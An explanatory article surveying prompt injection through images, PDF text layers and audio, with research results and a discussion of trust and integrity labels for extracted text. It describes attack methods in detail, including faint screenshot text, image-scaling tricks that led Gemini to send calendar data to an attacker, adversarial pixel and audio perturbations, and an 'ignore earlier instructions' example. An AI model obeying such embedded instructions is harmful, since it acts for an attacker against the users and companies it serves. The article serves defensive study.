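# Prompt injection through images and audio, and the trust labelling and logging of extracted text

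## What are prompt injection and trust labels?

Prompt injection is an attack on software that uses a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. The attacker prepares text, an image or a sound recording that makes the model follow instructions from someone not entitled to give them. The term dates from 2022, according to David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. In a passage reproduced in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, the software developer Simon Willison explains that he named it after SQL injection, an older attack in which words typed into a web form run as a command in the site's database.

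Prompt injection soon spread from typed text to images and audio. Schneier (2023), in *Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs*, reprints the abstract of a paper in which researchers steered two models, LLaVa and PandaGPT, by blending instructions into images and audio. An AI office assistant that opens scanned letters and voicemail regularly takes in words from strangers. Most of those words are harmless, and the assistant needs them to do its work. A trust label is a machine-readable mark on a piece of content that records whether the content comes from someone whose instructions the system may follow.

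### One stream of tokens

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words, or small units of picture or sound. It computes which token is likely to come next given the tokens so far, adds one, and repeats. The model's context is everything it receives before it produces its next output.

In a chat product, the context starts out as a list of messages, each with a role that records where it came from. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's account of how its models should behave, defines five roles. OpenAI writes system messages, the business that built the application writes developer messages, and the person using it writes user messages. The assistant role covers the model's earlier output, and the tool role covers what outside programs return when the model calls them. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, a Microsoft paper by Costa, Köpf and colleagues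 (2025), describes four roles, and the developer writes the system message.

Software joins the list of messages into a single string, as Costa and colleagues describe, and feeds the whole string to the model again at every step. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) explains that short markers called role tags separate the messages within the string. The tags show whose message each piece of text is, and therefore how much authority it has. A system message outranks a user's, and the model should treat a tool's output as information rather than as instructions. An image can be part of the same input. *A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models with Image-Only Perturbation* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical design in which the model receives image tokens and text tokens as one sequence.

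Role tags label text as instructions or data, but nothing in the design forces the model to treat the text accordingly. Databases had a similar weakness, SQL injection, which programmers fixed with parameterised queries. These keep the command separate from the user's input, so the database engine never interprets the input as a command. David C points out that a language model has no such separation to enforce, because inside it "there is only ever 'next token'". He therefore thinks the name "prompt injection" is harmful, because developers who know SQL injection expect a complete fix, and there may never be one for prompt injection.

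Companies train their models to respect the roles, which makes this behaviour more likely but does not guarantee it. Under OpenAI's rule, tool output, quoted text, images and audio have no authority by default, and the model should ignore instructions in them unless someone higher up has delegated authority to that content. OpenAI notes that its production models do not yet fully reflect the document that contains this rule.

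Ye and colleagues tested how strongly role tags affect a model's internal activity. They wrapped identical passages in different tags and trained a simple classifier to identify the tag from that activity. When they ran the classifier on text whose style suggested one role and whose tag gave another, its output mostly matched the style. Across 1,000 attempts to make a model leak data, the attacker's success rate rose from 2% where this mismatch between tag and classifier output was smallest to 70% where it was largest. This is good evidence that a tag works only as a hint in the models they tested, but it is weaker evidence about closed commercial models, because the method requires access to a model's internals.

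### Tools, agents and the accounts assistant

A model that only writes answers can do limited damage when it follows the wrong instruction. It can do more when the application gives it tools, which are programs that the application runs at the model's request. The application lists the available tools in the context, and the model produces either an ordinary answer or a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and supplies its input values. The application runs the tool, appends the result to the conversation as a tool message and queries the model again, repeating this until the model produces a final answer. An agent is a language model connected to tools in this way, so that its output can cause actions such as sending mail or paying a bill.

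The model can request a call but never runs it. Costa and colleagues stress that the application is responsible for carrying out the call or declining to. This means that ordinary software, which follows fixed rules and cannot be persuaded, could always refuse a call before it runs.

An employee might ask an agent in a company's accounts department to process today's invoices. The agent has tools to read the department's mail, extract text from scanned pages, transcribe recordings, change supplier details in the company's records, and make payments. A scanned invoice and a voicemail have arrived from outside the company. The scan contains a request for payment to a different account. Nobody at the company wrote the request, and the employee has not seen it. It could be genuine, since suppliers do change banks, or it could come from a criminal who sent the invoice in a supplier's name or altered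 a real one in transit.

Here, the source is the original scan together with anyone who could have written or altered its content. An extractor is software that turns an image or a recording into text, called extracted text. Optical character recognition (OCR) does this for the invoice, and speech transcription does it for the voicemail. When the model reads extracted text, it receives the content by the extraction route. Many current models can also take in the picture or sound directly, which is the native route. An agent may use both on the same invoice. The extraction route leaves a text that a person can read and store when inspecting what the model received, while the native route leaves only the picture or sound.

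### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

An injection is direct when the attacker writes to the model through the channel meant for users. OpenAI gives the example of a customer who tells a car dealer's AI sales assistant to ignore its earlier instructions and sell a car for a dollar. Customers may ask the assistant about cars, but they have no authority to change the dealer's terms.

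A prompt injection is indirect when the instruction arrives in material that the model was asked to process. The line on the scanned invoice is an indirect injection if a criminal put it there and the agent obeys it. Greshake, Endres and Abdelnabi (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, gave this form its name and its first systematic treatment. They observe that people had until then assumed that the user prompted the model. They showed that an attacker with no access to the application could plant text where the application was likely to retrieve it, and they demonstrated the attack on the GPT-4 chat in Microsoft's Bing search engine. *Generative AI Models* (2024), a report on risks for industry and public authorities, adds that an indirect injection can displace the user's request as well as the developer's instructions. In the invoice example, the employee in the accounts department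 is a victim and may not know that anything went wrong.

David C compares the model to a "confused deputy", the security term for a program that is tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. The criminal, who cannot pay himself from the company's account, tricks the agent into doing it. In David C's view, designers should therefore assume that an injection could do as much harm as giving the attacker the agent's tools.

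Prompt injection is different from jailbreaking, although the press and technical writers often use the terms interchangeably. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and tries to get the model to produce something its maker trained it to refuse, such as instructions for a weapon. No third party needs to be involved. Prompt injection, as Willison defines it, requires an application to combine trusted and untrusted text in one prompt.

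Sources disagree on whether jailbreaking is a form of prompt injection. OWASP, a software-security foundation, treats it as one in *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, the first entry in its list of risks to LLM applications. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classes a jailbreak as one kind of "direct prompting attack" and keeps indirect prompt injection as a separate class. An earlier edition of NIST's taxonomy put jailbreaking under direct prompt injection. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Willison called this a misclassification. A few weeks later, Willison (2024) published a post titled "Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing".

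Willison's narrower usage is more practical for images and recordings from outside, because prompt injection and jailbreaking call for different defences. A jailbreak is a request for something objectionable, so a filter or a well-trained model has at least a chance of detecting it from the content. An injected instruction may be for something the agent does every day. The accounts assistant exists to pay suppliers, so a safety filter would find nothing objectionable in the payment instruction on the scan. Any problem with the instruction lies in who wrote it. OpenAI's list of risks also separates models misled by a third party from models that do harm by obeying their user.

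### What a trust label records

Labels let software keep track of who wrote something, so the model doesn't have to work it out. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) traces the idea to Denning's 1976 work on information-flow control, a branch of computer security in which marks on data describe its security properties for as long as it stays in the system. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) contrasts this with ordinary access control, which decides whether an agent may use a given tool at all. The accounts assistant must be allowed to pay to be useful, so access control leaves the payment tool available to it. Labels stay with the data, and software can check them each time the agent asks to use the tool.

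The simplest scheme has two values, trusted and untrusted. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) describes the usual way of assigning them. The prompt is trusted because the system's designer wrote it, and the data is untrusted because it comes from an external source such as a retrieved document or a web page. Costa and colleagues likewise label system and user messages as trusted by default, and they store the label in a metadata field beside each message or tool result. The surrounding program uses this metadata, and text on an invoice cannot change it, whereas a role tag relies on the model, which may or may not act on it.

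A message's role and its trust label can also differ. OpenAI describes a user who pastes an article into a request for a summary without noticing that the article ends with an instruction to search his mail and forward what turns up. That message has the role "user", but a stranger wrote its last line. OpenAI's remedy is for the model to get the user's confirmation before it acts. A trust label should depend on who wrote the text, but that is harder to track than the channel the text came through, so a system that knows only the channel will sometimes get the label wrong. The same problem arises when an extractor turns a stranger's scan into clean text that appears to come from the company's own tool.

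Computer security calls this mark an integrity label and pairs it with a confidentiality label. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) sums up confidentiality as "who may observe this data?" and integrity as "what sources influenced this data?". Costa and colleagues make the difference exact by replacing the two-valued marks with sets of people. A document's confidentiality label is the set of people who may read it, and its integrity label is the set of people who could have written it. Suppose somebody merges a document labelled {A, B, C} with one labelled {B, C, D}. If the sets are readers, only B and C may read the result, because only they had permission to read both documents, but if the sets are writers, all four people could have contributed to it.

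Confidentiality and trust are independent, so each needs its own label. The company's list of supplier accounts is confidential and trusted, a public web page is neither, and the scanned invoice is probably confidential but comes from outside the company. A rule that keeps secrets inside the company would not stop a payment to a criminal's account, since the payment need not reveal any secrets.

A trust label does not indicate whether content is accurate. Most invoices from outside are correct, but they are still untrusted because the label concerns the right to give instructions. The agent may still take the amount due from an untrusted invoice. An employee who types the wrong supplier's name has given a trusted instruction that contains a mistake. OCR software may also introduce errors into the extracted text without any attacker, for example by reading a 3 as an 8. Costa and colleagues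 add that models misread requests and make needless tool calls even when all the data they receive is trusted, and a label would not detect those errors either.

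## How do instructions in an image reach the model?

The scanned invoice in the accounts example is a grid of coloured pixels, but a language model works on tokens. OCR software converts the pixels on the extraction route, and an image-processing component of the model converts them on the native route. The two conversions preserve different information, so an instruction lost on one route can survive on the other.

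### From picture to string

OCR software finds the areas of an image that resemble writing, identifies the characters and returns them as a string. The application pastes that string into the context, usually as a tool message. Suppose an invoice has a pale grey line at the foot of the page that asks for payment to a new account. If the software detects the line, it reaches the model in the same plain characters as the supplier's name and the total. The string doesn't preserve the colour, size and position that might make the line look odd to an employee.

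The string doesn't show who wrote it either, unless the application adds that information. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has a built-in AI assistant that users can ask about a screenshot of a web page. In *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, Chaikin and Kaul Sahib describe injecting instructions through this feature in October 2025. They put the instructions on a page in a faint colour close to the background's, so that a person would hardly notice them. When the user took a screenshot, Comet extracted the text and passed it to the model without distinguishing it from the user's question. The model then followed the instructions using the browser's tools. Such an assistant works inside the user's logged-in accounts, which may include email and a bank.

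The post describes a working demonstration and gives no success rate. Both researchers work for Brave, which makes a competing browser. Comet's code is not public, so they could not confirm that it used OCR. Their main finding, that the model received a stranger's words as if the user had typed them, does not depend on which software extracted the text. Chaikin and Kaul Sahib found much the same fault in another AI browser, Fellou, with no screenshot involved. Fellou sent a page's visible text to its model as soon as the user asked to open the page, and that text could override the user's request.

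### Text that is in the file but not on the page

A PDF can supply text without any text recognition. Howard (2026), in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, explains that a PDF may contain both instructions for drawing the page and machine-readable text, which software extracts separately. This text layer lets people search a document, copy a passage or use a screen reader. It need not match the visible page, so an agent's software that reads it can give the model words that appear nowhere on the page. Those words are lost if the software first renders the page as a picture.

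Howard made two versions of a school algebra quiz that looked identical on the page, each with five problems and an optional challenge. The text layer of one version also contained a sixth problem, an ordinary quadratic equation, and several requests to an AI solver. One was for the solver to identify its provider and version, one involved a cryptographic signature, and one borrowed from the film *The Shining*. Howard gave each version to the AI assistants Claude and Codex in a fresh session and asked for a complete worked answer sheet.

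Both assistants solved the hidden sixth problem, and neither added a problem to the clean version. Both ignored the signature request and the film reference, and neither visibly identified itself. Claude noted on its answer sheet that the sixth problem was in the text layer but not on the printed page. Codex wrote on its sheet that notes addressed to AI were document content, not instructions, but still gave the solution.

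Howard ran each assistant once on each version and did not control how either processed the PDF, so the four answer sheets cannot be used to estimate a failure rate. Whether the sixth problem was a prompt injection is also debatable, because the user had asked for complete answers to the quiz in the file. In Howard's view, the hidden text enlarged the job the user had authorised. A hidden line item on an invoice would do the same. An agent that refuses an obvious command in the text layer might still add the item to the amount it pays, because the item looks like the data the employee asked it to process.

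### From picture to tokens

On the native route, no step produces a string. The process often begins with resizing, because larger pictures use more tokens. For Claude, Anthropic counts one token for each patch of 28 by 28 pixels, so a picture w pixels wide and h pixels high uses ⌈w/28⌉ × ⌈h/28⌉ tokens, where the brackets mean rounding up. Each model limits both the length of the picture's longer side and its token count. The limits are 2,576 pixels and 4,784 tokens for Claude 4.7 and later models, and 1,568 pixels and 1,568 tokens for other Claude models. If a picture exceeds either limit, Anthropic shrinks it to the largest size that meets both.

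An A4 page scanned at 300 dots per inch measures 2,480 by 3,508 pixels. Under the lower limits it shrinks to 924 by 1,307, which leaves about a seventh of the pixels. Ten-point type shrinks from about 42 pixels high to about 16. Anthropic then pads the right and bottom edges with empty space to the next multiple of 28, which makes the image 924 by 1,316 pixels, or 33 × 47 = 1,551 patches. OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator* gives a more extreme example for GPT-5.6, a 6,000 by 6,000 pixel picture that takes 35,344 patches at its original size and 2,500 after resizing.

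The next step turns the picture into vectors, which are lists of numbers. In the typical design that Yang and colleagues describe, a vision encoder (a neural network for processing pictures) produces a sequence of vectors called visual tokens. The language model uses a different kind of vector for words, so a projection module converts the visual tokens to that kind before they join the text tokens in one sequence.

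Yang and colleagues write the probability of the whole answer y, built up token by token, as

P(y | x_p, x_v) = ∏ᵢ P(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁, x_p, x_v)

Here x_v is the image and x_p is the text of the prompt, and the formula uses both in the same way. The image can therefore affect every token of the answer, including those that name a tool and set its input values. Nothing in the formula limits the image to supplying facts.

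A language model processes its input in a series of layers, and Yang and colleagues also looked for the layers where it combines the picture with the prompt. They gave an open model, MiniGPT-4, pictures of animals with a question about the animal, and trained a classifier for each layer to identify the animal from the model's internal state. Rewording the question made little difference to the classifiers' accuracy, but asking about a plant instead lowered it by about 25% in a few middle layers. They conclude that the model combines the question with the picture in these layers. This would explain how a picture can change which task the model carries out as well as what it reports about the picture.

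When a model reads an image natively, a filter that searches text for suspicious instructions has no text to check unless the developer also runs OCR on the image. Even then, the OCR software and the model may receive different versions of the image.

### When resizing changes the words

When software shrinks a picture, it computes each new pixel from one or more pixels of the original, and it may give some of them more weight than others. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), by the security company Trail of Bits, compares this to sampling a patterned ribbon as it moves past. If the pattern changes faster than it is sampled, the reconstructed pattern can look completely different from the real one. Trail of Bits used this effect to make pictures whose instructions were invisible at full size but legible in the smaller copy.

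The attack worked on several Google products, including the Gemini command-line tool, the Gemini website, Vertex AI Studio and Google Assistant on an Android phone, and on Genspark, another company's AI service. In the command-line demonstration, a user uploaded a harmless-looking picture and the model sent data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker's email address. The model reached the calendar through Zapier, a service that connects applications, and the default configuration for Zapier approved every tool call without asking the user. Trail of Bits had to identify each product's resizing software and then fit the attack to it.

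The user had no good way to notice the instructions, because the command-line tool gave no preview of the resized image and Vertex AI Studio displayed the original. OCR on the original would probably miss the instructions too, since they are not legible there, so a developer who wants to see what the model received has to check the resized image.

Trail of Bits recommends limiting the dimensions of uploads instead of shrinking them. If shrinking is unavoidable, it recommends showing the user the picture the model will receive. Anthropic offers developers a setting that rejects oversized pictures, and it always rejects oversized screenshots from its computer-use tools. The developer's application then has to shrink the picture itself, so it has the same picture the model receives.

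### Legible text

An image can carry instructions to a model as text that anyone can read, text that people overlook, or a pattern of pixel changes that contains no readable text. People, text extractors and models differ in what they detect in each.

| Content | What a person sees | What an extractor returns | What the model takes in on the native route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legible text | The words, if the person looks at that part of the picture | The words, as ordinary characters | Visual tokens from which a capable model can read the words |
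| Text that people overlook | Apparently empty background | Often the words, with no sign that they were faint or tiny; sometimes nothing | The words, if they are legible in the resized copy |
| Pixel changes without readable text | An ordinary picture, perhaps with some visual noise | Only the text that the picture really shows | Visual tokens that make the attacker's chosen answer more likely |

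A model can follow instructions written in an image only if it can read them, and some early open models could not. In *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs*, Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) first tried adding a text prompt to the image, but this did not work on LLaVA or PandaGPT. In *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that MiniGPT-4, LLaVA and InstructBLIP failed to recognise even black text on a white background.

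Models that read text in images better are more useful for processing invoices, but they can also read an attacker's instructions. In *Image-based Prompt Injection*, Nagaraja, Wang and colleagues (2026) took everyday photographs from COCO, a public image collection, and wrote instructions on them to output a fixed phrase instead of describing the photograph. They then sent the images to OpenAI's GPT-4-turbo. The 12 wordings they tried in bright, plainly visible text succeeded in 73% to 100% of attempts.

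These rates probably overstate the risk to an agent working on a task. The researchers sent each photograph without any text, so the model had no user request to follow instead. Outputting a phrase is also a much less serious action than making a payment. GPT-4-turbo was several generations old by 2026, and the researchers tested no other model. They ran each photograph five times but do not state how many photographs they used. In one experiment they made 800 attempts with eight wordings at each text size, which would correspond to 20 photographs per wording.

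### Text that people overlook

An attacker who wants to avoid notice must make the text small or faint, which also makes it harder for the model to read. Nagaraja and colleagues measured this trade-off at five small text sizes and found that the average success rate fell from 38% at the largest to zero at the smallest. They also coloured the text to blend into its surroundings. The method that blended it most thoroughly succeeded in at most 10% of attempts, while the best compromise between hiding the text and keeping it readable reached 64%.

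The 64% success rate depended on the text's wording as well as its visibility. Text in the same colour and position succeeded in only 41% of attempts before the researchers added to its wording, which suggests that in some of the failures the model had read the text without obeying it. How well the text was hidden from people is less certain, because the researchers estimated this from differences between pixels and report no test with human viewers.

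An extractor also fails when text becomes too small or faint, but its limit may differ from the model's. Comet's software returned text that people could hardly see, and other software might have returned nothing from the same screenshot. If a developer uses OCR only to check pictures that the model takes in directly, text that is too faint for the OCR software but clear enough for the model would pass the check and reach the model.

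### Pixel changes without readable text

Wordless pixel changes use a different mechanism, which predates language models. The attacker starts with a picture x and a desired answer y\*, and a program searches for a change δ to the pixels that makes the model more likely to give that answer. In symbols, it looks for

min over δ of L(model(prompt, x + δ), y\*)

where L measures how far the model's output is from y\*. The attacker can also require δ to stay below some maximum size, so that the picture still looks normal. The program repeatedly computes how each pixel affects L and adjusts the pixels accordingly, which requires access to the internals of some model, though not necessarily the one that the victim uses.

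Bagdasaryan and colleagues turned to searching for pixel changes after plain text had failed. They had also tried to make the picture's vectors match those of a written prompt, but the image and text encoders came from different models and their vectors were too dissimilar. A match would also have erased the picture's content. Searching for pixel changes worked on both LLaVA and PandaGPT. In one example, a picture made PandaGPT output a phishing message when the user asked for a description.

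In other examples, the picture made the model state the attacker's instruction in its first reply. Chat applications put earlier replies back into the context, so the model then followed the instruction in later replies. The researchers point out that even a chatbot without web access is exposed, because a user may give it a picture from an email or a website.

These proofs of concept included individual examples but no success rates. The researchers had full access to both models and set no limit on how much they changed the pictures. The user could also read the attacker's instruction in the model's first reply. Later work removed several of these limitations.

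Zhang and colleagues made pictures that steer the tone or content of a model's answers without the instruction appearing in the reply. The answers still respond sensibly to the user's question. For example, a user who asks about a falling share price gets a relevant answer with a positive slant. The researchers limited the size of the pixel changes and tested 12 goals on three open models, using 15 pictures with 100 questions each.

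The share of answers with a positive tone rose from 11–18% on clean pictures to 41–44% on pictures designed to produce that tone. Making answers negative was harder: the share of negative answers rose from 16% to 33% on MiniGPT-4, hardly changed on LLaVA and fell on InstructBLIP. Pictures designed to insert an advertisement succeeded in 33–51% of cases, compared with none for clean pictures. The researchers used ChatGPT to check whether the answers were relevant to the question and the picture, and about 96% passed, so a user would have little reason to suspect anything.

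Some of the pictures were more effective than a written instruction. LLaVA answered in Spanish 1% of the time when the researchers asked for Spanish in the prompt, and 21% of the time when they built the same goal into the picture. Written words can produce only a fixed set of vectors, while small pixel changes can produce many others. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this wider range let the pictures reactivate abilities that LLaVA's training on image descriptions had suppressed.

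The pictures barely worked on GPT-4o, the only commercial model in the study. Those made with MiniGPT-4 often steered other open models, but on GPT-4o the share of positive answers fell from 28% to 23% and the share of negative answers rose from 5% to 6%. Neutral answers rose from 67% to 83%, but most of GPT-4o's answers were already neutral. The researchers suggest that unknown image processing or a different encoder may explain the weak effect. They did not test whether such pictures could make an agent take an action.

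Yang and colleagues altered an image's pixels so that when a user asked one question about the picture, the model answered a different question chosen by the attacker. The attack succeeded in 66% of cases on average across six open models and three image collections, with 500 examples from each collection. This average somewhat overstates the attack's success, because the researchers report the version that worked best on each target model. On Qwen2.5-VL, the attack succeeded in only 13% to 29% of cases.

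In *Covert Visual Prompt Injection against Commercial Multimodal Large Language Models*, Ding, Xia and colleagues (2026) attacked commercial models with pictures that combined pixel changes with a very faint overlay of text. They had no access to the models' internals, so they made the pictures with publicly available image encoders and relied on the effect carrying over. In one test, they tried to make the model produce a particular sentence instead of describing a picture. In the other, they tried to make it give a fixed wrong answer to a question about a picture.

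| Model | Chosen sentence, 100 pictures | Chosen sentence, 1,000 pictures | Fixed wrong answer, 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74% | 65% | 82% |
| GPT-5 | 53% | 54% | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 81% | 73% | 79% |
| Claude 4.5 | 7% | no result | 2% |

The results for the chosen sentence look stronger than they are. A language model scored how similar each output was to the attacker's sentence, and Ding and colleagues counted any score above 0.3 as a success. Average scores for the three vulnerable models were only 0.25 to 0.35, so many successes were loose matches. The results for the fixed wrong answer are more convincing. The average scores were 0.82, 0.58 and 0.79, almost the same as the success rates, which suggests that nearly every success was a close match. Ding and colleagues do not explain why Claude 4.5 resisted so much better than the other models.

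The attack by Ding and colleagues also combines hidden text with wordless pixel changes. On GPT-4o, removing the faint text lowered the success rate for the chosen sentence from 74% to 54%. They observed that the faint text had little effect by itself unless someone asked the model to look for text. An OCR check might find the faint text but would miss the pixel changes, which accounted for much of the attack's success.

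If the accounts assistant received invoices only by the extraction route, a wordless instruction would probably never reach the language model, because OCR software passes on only the characters it reads. None of these studies tested this directly. Written instructions would still reach the model. An attacker could also try to make the OCR software misread the page, but the result would still be text that a person or a filter could inspect.

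## How do instructions in a recording reach the model?

The voicemail in the accounts example starts as a sound wave, which software stores as a long list of measurements. On the extraction route, a transcriber turns the measurements into words. On the native route, part of the model turns the measurements into vectors, much as a vision encoder does with a picture. Sound adds a difficulty that a scanned invoice doesn't have, because a microphone can pick up several people at once, and perhaps only one of them is allowed to give the agent instructions.

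### From sound wave to text or tokens

Developers of voice agents call the extraction route a cascade. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a framework for testing voice agents, uses "cascaded" for agents that transcribe the user's speech, pass the text to a language model and convert the answer back into speech. It uses "audio-native" for agents that process sound directly at one or more of these stages. Some agents take in sound directly but use a separate program to speak the answer. For prompt injection, these belong with the native route because the attack arrives with the input.

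In a cascade, the transcript enters the context as ordinary text. *Audio2Tool* (2026), a test set of spoken requests, describes a typical arrangement in which OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper transcribes the request, and a text model receives the transcript along with tool definitions and instructions. In *Multilingual Long-Form Speech Instruction Following* (2026), a competition entry from the research institute KIT, the prompt has one slot that holds either the audio or the word "Transcript:" followed by the text. This label identifies the text as a transcript, but not who spoke or whether the speaker may give the model instructions.

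The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-ASR Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that takes in sound directly. An encoder condenses the sound into 12.5 vectors per second, and a projector connects the encoder to the language model. A one-minute voicemail therefore becomes about 750 vectors.

Some models round these vectors before the language model receives them. Chen, Wang and colleagues explain this step in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, a paper for the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. The software replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a fixed list:

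z_t = argmin over k of ‖e_t − c_k‖

Here e_t is the vector for moment t, c_k is entry k in the list, and z_t is the number of the entry closest to e_t, which becomes an audio token. Of the 13 models in the study, three worked this way, nine passed on the vectors without rounding, and one combined the two methods.

A native model may still treat speech much as a cascade does. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) compared audio models with cascades built on the same language models. Ultravox was almost indistinguishable from its matching cascade, while Qwen2-Audio behaved quite differently. Both relied on internal representations of text to make decisions. The models also retained information about the manner of speaking but did not use it. These results give little reason to expect a native model to detect a change of voice and give the new speaker less authority, although the study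 did not test that.

### Accurate transcription

Suppose a voicemail asks the accounts department to pay a supplier at a new bank. A perfect transcript contains that request as text, just like anything an employee types. A more accurate transcriber would only make the request more likely to reach the model intact.

Dorzhiev (2026), in *RIPA*, tested three spoken attacks on a simulated robot. He synthesised the speech, transcribed each attack once with Whisper and passed the text to the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which steered the robot. Each attack was meant to send the robot to the wrong zone. Two succeeded in all 30 runs. The third succeeded in 29, and the remaining run timed out.

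Transcription errors did little to stop the attacks. The word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and added words as a share of the words spoken, was 17%, 40% and 92% for the three attacks. In the attack with the 92% rate, Whisper destroyed the formatting marks that the attack imitated but preserved the destination, and the model acted on it.

These success rates are less solid than they look. Every run of an attack reused the same transcript, and Dorzhiev set the model to give its most likely answer each time, so 30 runs are close to a single trial. The software also put the transcript in the user message, where legitimate commands arrive, so the model had little basis for treating it as suspect. When Dorzhiev gave five models typed versions of the attacks, two models ignored the most direct attack in all 100 runs but followed the other two attacks every time. He tested the spoken versions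 only on DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

Plainly spoken instructions may be safer to give a model directly as audio than as a transcript. In *Render Before Reading*, Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) gave two audio models documents containing injected instructions, first as text and then as synthetic speech with no transcript. On GPT-Audio-Mini, 27.3% of the attacks succeeded as text and 1.3% as speech. On Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus, 50.5% succeeded as text and 15.8% as speech. Both models still completed the user's task in more than 90% of cases when given speech, so they had understood it. The researchers suspect that models learn to follow instructions mainly from text and to treat other inputs as content to describe or transcribe.

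If that is right, transcribing a voicemail puts a stranger's request into the form that the model is most likely to follow. The experiment used fixed attack wordings and did not cover sound that an attacker has altered to exploit the native route. Zhang, Baroian and colleagues present the audio result as a proof of concept.

### Transcribers that follow instructions

Many recent transcribers contain a language model, so they might carry out a spoken request or answer a spoken question instead of writing it down. When OpenAI released transcribers built on GPT-4o, Willison (2025) worried in *New audio models from OpenAI* that speech resembling an instruction might not appear in the transcript. He suggested that some sensitive applications stay with older systems such as Whisper.

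Willison's example came from the opposite task, turning text into speech. Jeff Harris of OpenAI had explained that an earlier model, when told to read aloud a question about the capital of Italy, would often say "Rome" instead. Harris expected this to be rare in the new text-to-speech model, which had extra training in reading a script exactly as written, but he did not rule it out. Neither Harris nor Willison gave a failure rate for transcription.

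A small measurement in *SpeechMapper* (2026) is consistent with this. The researchers gave the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct correct transcripts and asked it to repeat them. It did so almost perfectly, but in nine cases it corrected the text or continued past the end, for instance with passages from the Bible. The transcripts were ordinary, so a language model can stray from copying even without an attack. The researchers did not measure how often an attacker could cause such errors deliberately.

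An attacker who only wants the accounts assistant to read a request can say it aloud in the voicemail, without tricking the transcriber. The greater danger is to the record of the call, because a transcriber that follows the caller's instructions may leave out words he spoke or add a sentence he never said. An employee would need to listen to the voicemail to notice the change.

The Qwen Team trained Qwen3-ASR purely to transcribe and not to follow natural-language instructions in its prompt, partly to mitigate what the *Qwen3-ASR Technical Report* calls "instruction injection". The model still uses text in the system prompt as background knowledge. The report's description concerns instructions in the prompt, and resisting an instruction in the recording itself may be a different skill.

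The *Qwen-Audio-3.0-ASR Technical Report* (2026) describes a later model that accepts more direction: the target language, earlier context, words to listen for and instructions for polishing the text. The model has to follow the developer's polishing instructions while ignoring any that the caller speaks, just as other language models have to separate instructions from data. Polishing also makes tampering harder to spot, since the transcript differs from the speech by design.

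### Several people on one microphone

An employee might speak to the accounts assistant in an open-plan office while a colleague talks on the phone nearby, a radio plays, and somebody listens to a voicemail on loudspeaker. The employee is allowed to authorise a payment, and the colleague might be, depending on her job, but the radio presenter and the person who left the voicemail are not.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Piggybacking on Perception*, treat the user's voice as the only trusted part of such a scene. The microphone nevertheless delivers a single signal:

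y(t) = u(t) + a(t)

Software receives only the sum u(t) + a(t), where u(t) is the user's speech at time t and a(t) is the attacker's sound, and many different pairs of sounds could have produced that sum. An application can tell a scanned invoice apart from an employee's request because the invoice arrives as a separate file, but on a live microphone the request and the untrusted material share one channel. The microphone also picks up any sound within earshot, so nobody has to send the application a file.

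Online meetings have a similar problem. Chen and colleagues point out that an assistant may take in every participant's audio, which lets one of them inject instructions through it. They add that in a voice chat, the same input may contain both the user's request and the material the user wants analysed.

A transcript without speaker marks does not show who said what. If the voicemail plays while the employee is talking, the transcriber may return both in one paragraph, and the caller's sentence then looks like the employee's next instruction. A later program cannot recover the boundary from the text, so the system cannot give the speakers separate trust labels.

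Speaker separation software splits a mixed recording into tracks, ideally with one voice on each. It can show that a recording probably contains a second source of speech, but not which source is the user. The defence that Liu and colleagues built assumes that the dominant track is the user's. That is reasonable when the user is close to the microphone, but the defence would fail if a loudspeaker drowned her out or if she were silent.

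Speaker identification compares a voice with stored samples of known people. Liu and colleagues consider this requirement for samples impractical for agents that serve temporary or changing users. Attackers can also imitate a user by replaying a recording of their voice or cloning it with software, and researchers in earlier studies have fooled speaker recognition with imitated voices. A match is therefore better evidence that the voice sounds like a known person's than that the person is there and speaking.

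Correctly identifying a speaker's voice does not establish whose instruction it is. When a trusted employee reads a supplier's letter aloud, the instructions in it still come from the supplier, much as when a user pastes someone else's article into a request. For a voicemail from a new supplier, the company has no stored voice to compare with the recording.

### AudioHijack: a recording altered in advance

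Chen and colleagues studied an attacker who tampers with a recording before the user gives it to an audio model. The recording could be a meeting, an online video or a piece of music. The attacker cannot see or change what the user types or says, but knows the model's design and its weights, the numbers set during training. Both are public for many audio models.

Their method, AudioHijack, applies to sound the same kind of search that other attackers used on the pixels of a picture. Since the attacker doesn't know what the user will ask, the search program looks for a recording that works across many possible requests:

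min over x̂ of the average over c of L(M(x̂, c), r)

Here x̂ is the altered recording, c is a user request, and L again measures how far the model's output, M(x̂, c), is from the answer r that the attacker wants. Further terms keep the recording close to natural sound and increase the model's attention to it. As in the attack by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, the model first writes the attacker's instruction in its answer and may then follow it.

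Rounding the vectors makes this search harder, because a small change to the sound may not change the nearest list entry. Chen and colleagues worked around this by estimating the effect of each change. On SpeechGPT, one of the three models that round everything, the attack caused the intended behaviour in only 15% to 42% of attempts. SpeechGPT's list has 1,000 entries, while the other two models have more than 16,300 each and were as vulnerable as the rest.

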